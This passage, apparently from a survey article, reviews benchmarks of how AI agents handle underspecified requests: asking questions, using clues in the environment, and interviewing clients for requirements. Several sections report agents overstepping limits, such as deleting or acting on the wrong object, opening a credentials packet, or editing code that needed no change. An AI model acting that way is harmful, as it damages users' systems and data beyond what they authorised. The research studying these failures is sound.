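In the last row, where a constraint was missing, none of the runs succeeded. Agents asked something in 4.9% of them, and the matching runs on the full version succeeded 64.8% of the time, so the estimated gain from answers is about 0.049 × 0.648, or 3.2 percentage points. The gain is small because agents hardly ever asked, even though answers would have helped. A request that leaves out a rule against opening a file looks complete to an agent, unlike a request with no goal, where the agent can tell that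 something is missing.

The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user's reply would restore everything the researchers had removed, and it doesn't account for any rule the agent broke before it asked.

How often agents asked questions also depended heavily on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. One DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but in 3.0% in another harness, OpenClaw. Developers who want agents to ask more questions might therefore do better to change the harness than to wait for a new model.

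### Acting on the wrong thing

Ji and colleagues studied what agents do when they guess, in a test of 69 routine jobs in running software systems. They include deleting stale branches (old side copies of a project's code), rolling back a release and shortening how long a system keeps its debugging logs. Each job is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool. The test is called UnderSpecBench, and it varies the instruction in three ways:

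- Intent clarity, with four levels, is how plainly the instruction says what to do.
- Target certainty, with four levels, is how precisely it identifies the object. The clearest level gives a full and unique name, and the vaguest uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius, with two levels, is how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The same operation takes place either somewhere contained or on a system that other people share.

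These make 32 versions of each job (4 × 4 × 2) and 2,208 prompts in all. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same in all 32 versions. A program compared the system's state before and after each run to see whether the agent had touched the wrong object or done more than the job required.

The test covered five combinations of model and harness, with nobody confirming their actions. They crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

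Vague wording about the target object reduced accuracy the most. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest wording, this fell to 8.6%, and the agent acted on the wrong object in 75.1%. Vague wording about the action lowered the correct share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. If only one object fits the description, an agent can often work out what the user wants done to it.

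Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected other people (64.0% of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5%). A careful colleague would presumably hesitate more before changing a shared system.

Agents that didn't act asked a question, refused, or stopped after a step such as an analysis or a trial run. The share of all runs that ended in a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek V4 to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Refusals never exceeded 2.5%. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but only slightly more often as the blast radius grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that an uncertain target gives the agent something specific to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while danger alone doesn't.

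Here too, the harness affected how often the model asked questions. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 10.5% of runs in an open-source one. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex gives the model an explicit way to question the user, but they didn't test that.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

To benefit from asking a question, an agent has to notice that information is missing, ask for it and use the reply. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured these steps separately. They started from 500 reports of bugs and other issues in 12 Python projects, each detailed enough for a programmer to fix the problem. A language model wrote a shorter version of each report that left out much of the detail. Agents then worked with the original report (the Full setting), only the short version (Hidden), or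 the short version and the chance to question a simulated user who had the original (Interaction).

The models didn't ask questions unless prompted to. Even with encouragement, most had trouble telling a shortened report from a complete one. Claude Sonnet 4 got this right 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84%, while the other four models did notably worse.

When the instructions required agents to ask questions, every model fixed significantly more bugs than in Hidden, with an improvement of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its own performance in Full, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54%. These results show what agents can gain from asking, but not whether they would ask at the right time if given the choice. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

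Some agents received useful information and ignored it. The simulated user could say which files needed changing, and most models did better on the bugs where they asked for this. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse on those bugs, apparently because it still searched the code for the same files. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that operate apps for a user, describes two other ways agents misused answers. Some followed the reply but broke a requirement from the original request. Others asked several questions at once and then matched the answers to the wrong questions.

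Follow-up questions help agents, as they do human interviewers. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed information from 750 programming problems and scripted the user's replies. GPT-5-Coder raised 66% of the missing technical requirements in its first reply and had clarified 95% by the end of the conversation. It took about 1.5 turns on average to clarify each one, compared with 2.4 for the slowest model. This average counts only the requirements an agent clarified, so an agent that found the easy ones and then stopped asking would look efficient.

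Agents ask much more when a test gives them an obvious way to ask. Pu and colleagues gave five models a tool for questioning the user. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of runs and the other four models used it in 50% to 73%. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all of the original tasks. After information was removed, it solved 47% of them in at least one of three attempts without answers from the user, and 78% with answers.

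A sentence about the user in an agent's instructions can also change how often it asks questions. In 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions said that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help. It asked 124 when the instructions said the user was very busy, and it gained less from the answers. The models that rarely asked questions in AM-Bench might therefore ask more in a different setup.

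### Which removals are harmless

Deleting words from a request doesn't always create a gap that matters. An agent may be able to infer the missing detail, or may not need it. Pu and colleagues checked this by trial instead of relying on a judgment about the wording. They altered 13 office tasks in more than 200 ways, ran an agent several times on each result, and sorted the altered tasks by what happened:

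| What happened in repeated trials | Text deleted | Text replaced with vague words |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always failed | 146 | 173 |
| The agent sometimes succeeded, with varying results | 54 | 39 |
| The agent reliably succeeded | 15 | 5 |
| The altered request was a different, valid task | 18 | 12 |

The last row covers cases such as a request for all users aged 18 to 34 with the age range removed. An agent that lists every user has fulfilled the new request, so its response is not a failure to notice a gap. The log-file request without the word "old" is similar.

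Only 15 of the 233 deletions, about 6%, were reliably harmless. The rate for ordinary omissions is probably much higher, because the method was designed to favor details that seemed important and hard to guess. In another set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11 of the 12 from which the researchers had removed background, such as the meaning of a term or who should receive a report. It solved only 37% of those that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a date range.

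Vague wording did more harm than deletion in this experiment. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to pick a file confidently, while a complete absence may alert it to the gap. In AM-Bench, however, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. The two results may not conflict, because the ambiguous versions in AM-Bench often kept part of the original information, such as where to submit the work. The harm from vague wording probably depends on how much information it keeps.

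An agent should ask only about missing details that matter. GPT-5.2 was not very good at telling essential details from unnecessary ones. On the office tasks, it asked in 74% of runs where the missing detail was essential and in 58% of runs where it was unnecessary.

### Well-cited answers to a different question

Deep research agents search the web and scientific literature, then write long reports with citations. A misunderstanding is harder to spot in a report than in a program that fails its tests. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed three kinds of detail from research questions: the scope (such as a place, period or population), precise technical terms, and preferences about the answer. They then graded each report by how well it answered the original question.

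One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across one set of questions, removing all three kinds of detail lowered the average score by 60% to 65%, depending on the agent. However, the agents' sources supported their claims about as often as before, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem.

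Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' reactions into three groups: asking the user, stating an assumption and proceeding, or showing no awareness that anything was missing. These are the results for the versions with the most detail removed, on two of the three sets of questions:

| Agent | Questions | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
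| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Another language model sorted the responses, and its labels closely matched people's on a sample of 192. Its labels depended only on what the agents had written, so an agent that noticed the missing information without mentioning it would count as unaware.

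Stating an assumption didn't lead to better reports. In three of the four kinds of altered question, agents that stated one lost more points than those that showed no awareness of the gap. Agents may be more likely to mention a gap when it is serious, and they would do worst on those questions anyway, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The test also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. A researcher who meant something else and reads "I have assumed that you mean patients who cough up blood" knows to ask again.

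### Grading against a rule that nobody stated

The zero success rate in AM-Bench is less damning than it looks because of how the requests were altered. For the meeting task, Huang and colleagues removed the ban on opening protected material, but they also told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". In addition, they removed a warning from one tool's description that its validation packet contained credentials and wasn't needed. An agent that opened the packet was therefore following its instructions. A human assistant might well have opened it too, but the researchers tested no people.

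The versions with an ambiguous constraint are somewhat better evidence against the agents, because the request still told them not to fetch material that was clearly secret, and compliance was only 46.6%. But the tool's description in these versions presented the packet as something used to complete the submission, so an agent may have had to open it to find out what it contained.

One reply is that the grade describes what happens to the user, whoever is at fault. If the agent exposes the administrator's passwords, the administrator is harmed just as much even if nobody had forbidden it. On this reading, the zero measures how much depends on stating the rule, and it supports Huang and colleagues' advice that users should state their constraints before anything else. It provides little evidence about whether the agents were careless.

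A better reply is to use tasks in which the agent can work out a safe action from what it can see. In UnderSpecBench, an agent told to delete "the old one" can look at the branches and see that several fit. It doesn't need to know a hidden rule to see that it should ask or stop, and neither counts as crossing a boundary. When the action is vague but only one object fits, the agent can often infer the right action. This makes the agents' mistakes harder to excuse. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their program recognizes only one correct action for each job, so it may occasionally penalize a sensible alternative. They also note that someone who worked at the company would have other ways to tell which branch the user meant.

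Pu and colleagues' trials offer a similar check. For 54 of the 233 deletions, the agent sometimes succeeded without the missing text. This suggests that the agent could fill these gaps, although some successes may have been lucky guesses.

### What researchers delete and what people omit

People leave out what seems obvious to them, while a researcher or a language model deletes whatever the test calls for, so the results may describe gaps that seldom occur in real requests. Hardly anyone would give an agent the location of a file and no task, as one version in AM-Bench does. In surveys of business people by Burnay and colleagues, respondents expected to explain, without being asked, why they needed a new system, but not to mention the laws that apply to their business. If users of agents are similar, missing goals are rare and missing constraints are common. The agents in AM-Bench asked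 most often about missing goals and least often about missing constraints, so agents may ask even less often in ordinary use than the benchmark's averages suggest.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened bug reports with real reports that people had judged incomplete. The real ones contained more code, error messages and instructions for reproducing the problem, as well as unfinished sentences. An agent could use some of that material to find the bug, so the shortened reports may exaggerate the harm from missing information. The researchers kept using the shortened reports because nobody had complete, correct versions of the real ones to compare against.

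Other researchers have tried to make their deletions more realistic. Wen and colleagues collected 176 pairs of questions from three junior researchers, each pairing a question that had led to an unsatisfactory report with its rewritten version. The rewritten versions added scope in 45% of cases, technical terms in 37% and preferences in 33%, so Wen and colleagues removed these three kinds of detail in their test. A language model asked to tell the artificial questions from real ones was right 58% and 54% of the time in two attempts, little better than chance. Li and colleagues had two experts rate how natural 50 of their altered requests sounded. The average was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for real questions from a programmers' website.

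Both checks concern how a request sounds, but a request can sound natural and still omit something its writer would always have included. The 176 pairs are more useful because they record what people really left out. However, they come from three people and include only omissions that a person eventually noticed. Some newer tests start from requirements that people naturally omit.

### Users who know every answer

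The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* has the full bug report, and Pu and colleagues' simulated user has the original task and the exact text that they removed. Real users supply missing information less readily. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative, gave complete information early and lacked genuine uncertainty. The agent succeeded more often with many of these simulated customers than with people, which the researchers call an "easy mode".

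Simulated users made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

Researchers have responded by limiting what the simulated user may say. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the simulated user answers direct questions from a short list of hidden facts and declines to answer anything else, although it may correct a wrong value that the agent states. Some evidence suggests that tighter limits help. In an earlier test of customer service agents, the simulated user made mistakes in 40% to 47% of conversations on tasks carried over from previous work, but in only 16% on new tasks that constrained its behavior more.

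Simulated users can also give accurate answers without giving too much away. *AppWorld-UL* reports that its researchers read 312 of the simulated user's replies and judged four to be wrong. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested whether its simulated user volunteered details. With one of the two assistants tested, 31% of the simulated user's answers contained two or more hidden details, but the assistant had nearly always asked about those details, or at least their topic.

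These checks address the complaint that simulated users make mistakes or talk too much, but not the possibility that a real user has no answer. Even the people in Zhou and colleagues' study read from a card describing what the customer wanted, so they had less to be unsure about than someone with a problem of their own. A simulated user that draws on a correct description of the task can be unhelpful, but it can't be sincerely mistaken in the way the administrator can be about whether his old log files have copies.

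## Agent tests in which the answer lies in the environment

The administrator's server holds clues to some of what he left out of his request. If somebody has copied last month's logs into a folder called "outage - keep", an agent can work out without asking that those files matter. Several recent tests leave the missing information where the agent can find it, then measure whether the agent looks. In other tests, researchers delete information from the task, and the agent often has no way to discover what they removed.

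### The unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that an environment carries evidence of what people want. In its main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. A robot programmed only to reach the door would break the vase. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and if she didn't mind breaking the vase, she would probably have done so by now. Because the vase is intact, the robot infers that she has been avoiding it, and avoids it too.

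To make this inference, the robot considers various preferences that Alice might have. For each one, it simulates what she could have done before it arrived and works out how likely she was to leave the room in its present state:

P(room now | preferences) = the sum of P(past | preferences) over every past that ends with the room as it is now

It looks for the preferences that make the present room most likely, then weighs them against its instructions.

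For example, suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in ten. If Alice didn't care, the vase would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving all 20 crossings. If she cares and always avoids it, it is certain to survive, so an unbroken vase is about eight times as likely if she cares. After only two crossings, the vase would survive 81% of the time even if she didn't care, so the robot would learn very little from finding it unbroken.

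The inference therefore depends on a model of how Alice has behaved. Shah and colleagues assume that she nearly always takes the best action for her goals when the choice makes a large difference, and acts almost at random when it doesn't. The robot also needs to know roughly where she went and for how long. In one of their small simulated worlds, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered some routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it left the vase alone.

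The robot can also infer tasks this way. It saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, concluded that Alice wanted apples, and picked more. This inference was more fragile than the one about the vase. If the robot overestimated how long Alice had been in the orchard, it concluded that she didn't want apples much, because she had picked only two.

Finally, the robot has to know which parts of the scene people are responsible for. For example, programs write log files whether or not anyone wants them, so a directory with three years of logs may only mean that nobody has cleaned it up. An agent that didn't know this might conclude that the administrator collects logs. The hand-made folder is much better evidence of what people want because somebody had to choose to create it.

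Shah and colleagues gave their robot the rules of its world and a list of features that might matter, assumptions they describe as unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the method to more complicated simulated environments by working backwards from the observed state, but concludes that evidence from the state can't fully replace other information about what people want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as one of many kinds of human feedback, alongside rewards and punishments. Language-model agents don't usually run such calculations, but they can use the same kind of evidence.

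### Requirements that developers worked out later

A software repository holds a project's code and change history, which record years of people's choices. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use a repository to recover requirements that a request leaves out. It used 163 real requests from 31 Python and Java projects, 113 for bug fixes and 50 for new features. The requests kept their original wording, so the omissions were ones people had actually made.

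The researchers had a language model examine each request, the repository, the developers' discussion and the change they finally accepted. The model listed decisions that the change depended on but the request didn't state. Another model checked the list, and two of the researchers reviewed every item. The researchers found an average of 4.53 unstated requirements per task. About 1.2 of these concerned what the change should do and its scope, and about one concerned how the code should communicate with other software. The rest covered technical context, business rules, the meaning of data, and conventions for organizing and naming code.

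One request came from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. A user had reported that importing tab-separated (TSV) files removed spaces from the ends of values, even with trimming switched off. The same part of the program also imports comma-separated (CSV) files, which the report didn't mention. The developers changed only the TSV import. An agent that changed both would have fixed the reported bug but also altered the results for people who hadn't complained.

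The researchers paired six models with three harnesses and ran each pair twice on every task. On average, 31.5% of runs passed the project's tests, and the best pair, Kimi K3 in the OpenCode harness, reached 49.7%. A language model then read each failed run and recorded the stage where it first went wrong. Depending on the pair, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed because of missed requirements, which were the largest cause of failure for most pairs.

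Agents did best on the purpose and scope of the change and worse on implementation details. In Claude Code, they covered 54.2% of the unstated requirements about code structure, the lowest figure for any category in that harness. In Codex, they covered 42.0% of the requirements about code structure and 41.9% of those about the meaning of data. Similarly, human analysts in the Madrid experiments learned about the central parts of a domain more easily than the peripheral parts.

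The harness also affected why runs failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 40% of tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but missed requirements caused 26.4% of its runs to fail in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code. In Codex, it more often understood the request but wrote faulty code.

These figures probably overstate how often agents overlooked something they could have found. Zhou and colleagues assigned each failure to its earliest cause, so a run that missed a requirement and also contained a coding mistake counted as a missed requirement. They also accepted the developers' final change, which the agents couldn't see, as evidence for a requirement. In the OpenRefine example, an agent could see that TSV files had their own settings but not that the developers would leave CSV alone, though a cautious programmer might well have made the same choice.

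### A bug that somebody has already fixed

An easier test is to give agents a request that rests on a false assumption they can check. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) took 200 real bug reports, installed the developers' correct fix for each, and gave agents the original report. The request assumed that the bug still existed, but an agent could discover otherwise by trying to reproduce it or by reading the project's history, where the fix was the latest change. The agent then only had to leave the program alone, though it could still add tests or comments.

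The agents changed the program anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and harness. Situations like this are common in practice. Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that duplicates can make up to 49% of bug reports, and somebody may fix a bug before an agent gets to the second report.

The researchers then tried four sets of instructions on two of the models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent correctly left the program alone:

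| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to check first didn't help by itself. In 79.5% of runs under the third set of instructions and 81.0% under the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected that the bug was gone, but it was much more likely to leave the code alone under the fourth. Apparently, agents often found that the request was based on a mistake but still treated it as requiring a change. More reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

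When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only the bug report, it looked at the project's history in 63.8% of the runs in which it correctly left the code alone, and in 31.4% of those in which it didn't. It was also more likely to have reproduced the bug before editing in the successful runs. These comparisons don't prove that the checks caused the better results, since some bugs may have been easier both to check and to recognize as fixed. But when the researchers removed the history and left the agent to set up the software itself, its success rate fell from 65.0% to 50.0%, which suggests that it relied on the evidence.

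Allowing an agent to make no changes can also make it more likely to leave a real bug unfixed. In 150 further tasks, the researchers installed an incorrect or incomplete fix, so the program still needed work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the program unchanged in 70.7% of runs when it had only the bug report, and in 81.3% when the instructions allowed it to say that the bug was gone. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 77.3% and 93.6%. An agent that tries one example from the report and sees the right result may wrongly conclude that the bug is completely fixed.

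### Clues on a simulated phone

Program tests can't check whether an agent respected somebody's privacy or noticed that a user has poor eyesight. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 scenarios that do. Most of the apps and settings in them come from the iPhone, and a language model simulates the phone by following written rules. The agent receives a short request and a list of things it can inspect or change. It can't ask questions. The scenarios cover four kinds of unstated requirement:

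- inferring a goal from the context, such as letting emergency contacts through when the user asks for silence during a medical appointment
- avoiding irreversible damage
- protecting private information, such as internal comments about prices in an email thread that the user wants to forward to a vendor
- adapting to a user's needs, such as using larger text for someone with a vision impairment.

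One of their examples of irreversible damage, "Delete old documents to free up space," is very similar to the log-file request. The user doesn't want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. An agent that deletes the largest old files will free the most space but may destroy work that nobody can replace. Such a scenario can require the agent to check the backup's status before it deletes anything. This is a good way to grade, because an agent that doesn't check might still delete only backed-up files by luck.

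In another scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods isn't enough, because the phone is sending different sound to each ear and the volume is much higher on the right. One agent connected the AirPods, then read the phone's audio settings and found both problems. It combined the two channels, centered the balance and restarted the podcast, which had paused when the agent changed the settings. The user may not have known about the volume balance, so she could hardly have mentioned it.

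The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%, and the weakest model in 4.9%. The models more often met some of the requirements, and GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of them per scenario.

The researchers selected scenarios for their difficulty, so the 48.3% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in everyday use. They had a language model revise each scenario until another model failed it or the revisions reached a limit. After people had edited and reviewed the scenarios, the researchers kept only those on which at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one met every requirement. This excluded any scenario that all the models passed, and most ordinary requests may be of that kind. The selection could also have affected the ranking, because the researchers later tested some of the models they had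 used to choose scenarios. The models are also at least about a year old.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met some requirements but missed others that it could have discovered, and they describe three patterns of failure. Agents acted on what they saw at the start without looking for anything else, such as a calendar conflict. They turned on a main feature but missed other settings that it depended on. They also changed settings without considering whether the change should be temporary. An agent can't deduce a setting such as a phone's volume balance by reasoning alone. Extra reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 1.5 percentage points and didn't help the other models, much as Gloaguen and colleagues found with bug reports.

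The researchers based the right answers on their own expectations, though two experts had to agree that each requirement was discoverable and widely shared. Users may differ more than the experts did. For example, some people who ask for silence want it even from their emergency contacts.

### Choosing what to check

An agent could inspect everything before it acts, but each check takes time, and a real server has far more to inspect than these simulated phones do. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose a method called EnvProbe for deciding which beliefs to check. The agent keeps a list of what it believes about its environment. Before each action, it follows these steps:

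1. It proposes an action, such as deleting the files in a directory.
2. It scores each belief by adding four numbers: how important the belief is to the task, how directly the proposed action depends on it, how long ago the agent last checked it, and how unsure the agent says it is.
3. If the highest score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, it inspects that part of the environment.
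4. It corrects the belief and makes a new plan. If no score is high enough, it carries out the original action.

In the log example, "the backup job covers this directory" would score high because the task depends on it and deletion can't be undone, while an assumption about the server's clock would score low.

Song and Cai tested EnvProbe with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in simulated worlds that change while the agent works. They measured the share of the agent's beliefs that were correct at the end. On tasks with a chain of software tools, the share was 43.1% with EnvProbe and 31.3% when the agent checked at regular intervals. On tasks about moving objects and finding routes, the gain was only 3.8 percentage points, from 30.3% to 34.1%. This smaller gain is doubtful, because in another comparison on such tasks, possibly from different runs, an agent that never checked anything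 scored 38.7%.

The agent's own uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes, which makes sense because an agent may be sure of something it has silently assumed. When Song and Cai left uncertainty out of the score, the share of correct beliefs on the tool tasks rose from 43.1% to 48.8%. When they left out importance instead, it fell to 27.1%. But leaving out uncertainty also reduced the share of completed tasks from 20.5% to 8.2%. Each check took a step that the agent could have used for the task, so it sometimes got less done even though it knew more about its surroundings.

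EnvProbe starts from a list of beliefs that somebody has already written down. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, address an earlier problem, which is noticing that a question is about more than its words suggest. If someone asks "Where is Lin Wei?", they may want to know whether she is free to talk. AURA handles the question in four steps:

1. It reads what anyone could see, such as that Lin Wei is in the café.
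2. A language model writes down what the person literally asked, what else they might want to know, and a gap score from 0 to 1 for how far apart these are. In this example the score is 0.6.
3. The score sets the maximum number of checks, from none for a plain question to five for the widest gap. A score of 0.6 allows three.
4. The agent makes its checks and answers. Here it stops after two, when it learns that Lin Wei is busy.

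AURA's answers to 100 questions about a simulated town with five inhabitants scored 0.804 out of 1 for how well they covered the person's unstated need. An agent that chose its checks in the usual way, without first considering what the person might want, scored 0.733, and one that made no checks scored 0.223. Most of AURA's advantage came from questions about whether somebody was available.

Li and colleagues also tested a simpler version that kept the limit on checks but ignored the model's suggestions about what to inspect, and it scored higher still, at 0.827. The gap score was a poor measure of how much checking would help, since questions with higher gap scores tended to benefit less. It seems to be useful mainly for deciding whether to check at all. People who compared the answers with the facts rated AURA's as less accurate than the ordinary agent's. AURA's answers were also nearly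 twice as long, so trying to anticipate what someone wants may lead an agent to say more than it has checked.

On 50 plain factual questions, AURA made 82% fewer checks than an agent that used every available tool, but it was less accurate. On 30 questions where some tools were off limits for privacy reasons, AURA never used a forbidden tool, while an agent that planned its checks from the wording of the question used one in 78.9% of cases. The test world was very simple, and the method added nothing in other tests where the agent already had the relevant facts or couldn't reach them. But the results show that inspection can intrude on privacy as well as take time. For example, Lin Wei may not want an assistant to look up her mood when a colleague only asked where she was.

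### Early assumptions in long tasks

A belief that is correct at the start of a task may become wrong later, and a wrong belief may affect everything that follows. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As they gradually lengthened the tasks, success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came at a different task length in each setting.

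They sorted failures into seven categories, including false assumptions. In one example, a user asks an agent to change the permissions on all files except his own, and the agent guesses which files are his without checking who owns them. In another, an agent writing database queries assumes that every table has a "created_at" column and keeps inventing similar column names.

False assumptions and two kinds of memory failure together accounted for 27.5% of the failures. The other 72.5% came from planning mistakes, misread instructions, trouble with the environment and errors carried over from earlier steps. However, these categories understate how common unexamined assumptions are. Wang and colleagues count it as an environment failure when an agent keeps using a database's old column names after somebody has changed them. They count it as an accumulated error when an agent forgets to exclude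 deleted records from an early table, then bases all its later totals on that table. In both cases, the agent would have found the mistake by checking what it had taken for granted. The researchers observe that in long tasks, agents tend to build on an early misunderstanding when they should ask for clarification or make a new plan.

For the log files, this means an agent shouldn't rely on a check it made an hour ago if the situation could have changed since. Before it deletes anything, it can check again whether a program has opened one of the files, but it needn't recheck the server's name.

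Written evidence can also be out of date. Many repositories contain files that tell agents how to work on the project. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to fix a bug and, in some runs, the instruction file gave an old command for running the project's tests. The command ran no tests and failed quietly. Agents fixed the bug in all 120 runs, though they did some extra work when they met the old command. They can therefore recover from a stale document when they have another way to check the result.

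They were less reliable at reporting the problem. Claude Sonnet mentioned the outdated test folder in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the faulty function, but in none of 20 when the report was more general. It usually ran into the bad command while checking its fix in the first group, and while trying to reproduce the bug in the second. After a run in the second group, the next agent to read the file would have the same trouble. An out-of-date retention policy could do more damage, because deleting the wrong records produces no error message.

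### When looking can't settle the question

Sometimes two different preferences could explain the same evidence. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulated worlds, Alice started with two batteries and a toy train. When the robot arrived, one battery was gone and the train was running. The robot inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries, because either preference would explain what it saw. This did no harm in the experiment, since both preferences led the robot to put the other battery in the train when it ran low. But the robot would have done the same if Alice had been saving that battery for a torch.

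The administrator's idea of "old" could be just as uncertain. Suppose the agent finds two clean-up programs on the server, one that deletes logs after 30 days and another that deletes them after 90. Perhaps they handle different kinds of log, or perhaps he replaced one and forgot to remove it. The agent could check for further evidence, such as which program ran last. If it still can't tell which rule applies, it can safely treat files older than 90 days as old under either rule, provided that nothing else protects them. It would then be uncertain only about files between 30 and 90 days old.

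Inspecting the environment helps even less when the missing fact is a permission. If the delete command works, the agent's account can delete files, but the billing team may not have agreed to lose its logs. Past behavior is also weak evidence, because an earlier administrator may have deleted the same kind of file every quarter against the company's rules. A written policy can settle the question if it is current and clearly covers these files. Without such a policy, the agent can't find the answer on the disk, because somebody with the authority to decide still has to do so.

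Shah and colleagues' robot faces a related conflict. Its inferences from a room usually favor leaving things as they are, while its instructions require a change. In their experiments, the robot added the two together, using a weight the researchers chose. They suggest a better robot might tell Alice about the conflict and ask her about it.

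## Language models as requirements interviewers

When an agent can't find the missing information in its environment, it has to ask somebody, as an analyst does in an interview. In several recent studies, a language model takes over the analyst's whole job, interviewing a client about software that doesn't exist yet, and the researchers count how many of the client's requirements it uncovers. The Madrid group measured the same recall in people, whose reports contained 35% to 42% of the facts on the list.

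### Hidden requirements for 101 websites

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with 101 website descriptions from an existing collection of programming tasks. Three doctoral students rewrote each description as a full list of requirements. They then wrote a short request for each site that kept its main functions, such as searching for stocks and generating reports, and left out the details. The 632 listed requirements missing from the requests, about six per site, became the hidden requirements. Each concerns interaction (such as how a search works), content (such as which fields a page shows) or style (such as layout).

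A language model plays the client. The interviewer can ask it up to 20 questions, one at a time, and chooses when to stop. After each question, a second model decides whether the question bears on a hidden requirement that hasn't come up yet. If it does, the client reveals only that requirement. Otherwise, the client politely says that it doesn't care about that.

Seven models conducted the interviews, and the best of them found about a third of the hidden requirements:

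| Model | Average turns | All hidden requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 31% | 23% | Under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 19% | 13% | Under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 20% | 19% | Under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 12% | 16% | Under 1% |
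| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 8% | 12% | Under 1% |

Longer interviews didn't necessarily uncover more requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns and did no better than Qwen3, which stopped after about four. Useful questions tended to come late in the conversation. When the models could reason before each question, they asked useful questions earlier, but most found no more requirements in total. DeepSeek found 19% of the requirements with reasoning, down from 32% without it, partly because it ended its interviews sooner.

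*The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn't Code* (2026) describes a test in which agents question a user before writing a specification. Claude Code and Cursor usually asked as many questions as they were allowed, but this didn't necessarily improve their specifications. Gemini CLI stopped early even when instructed to continue until it was confident.

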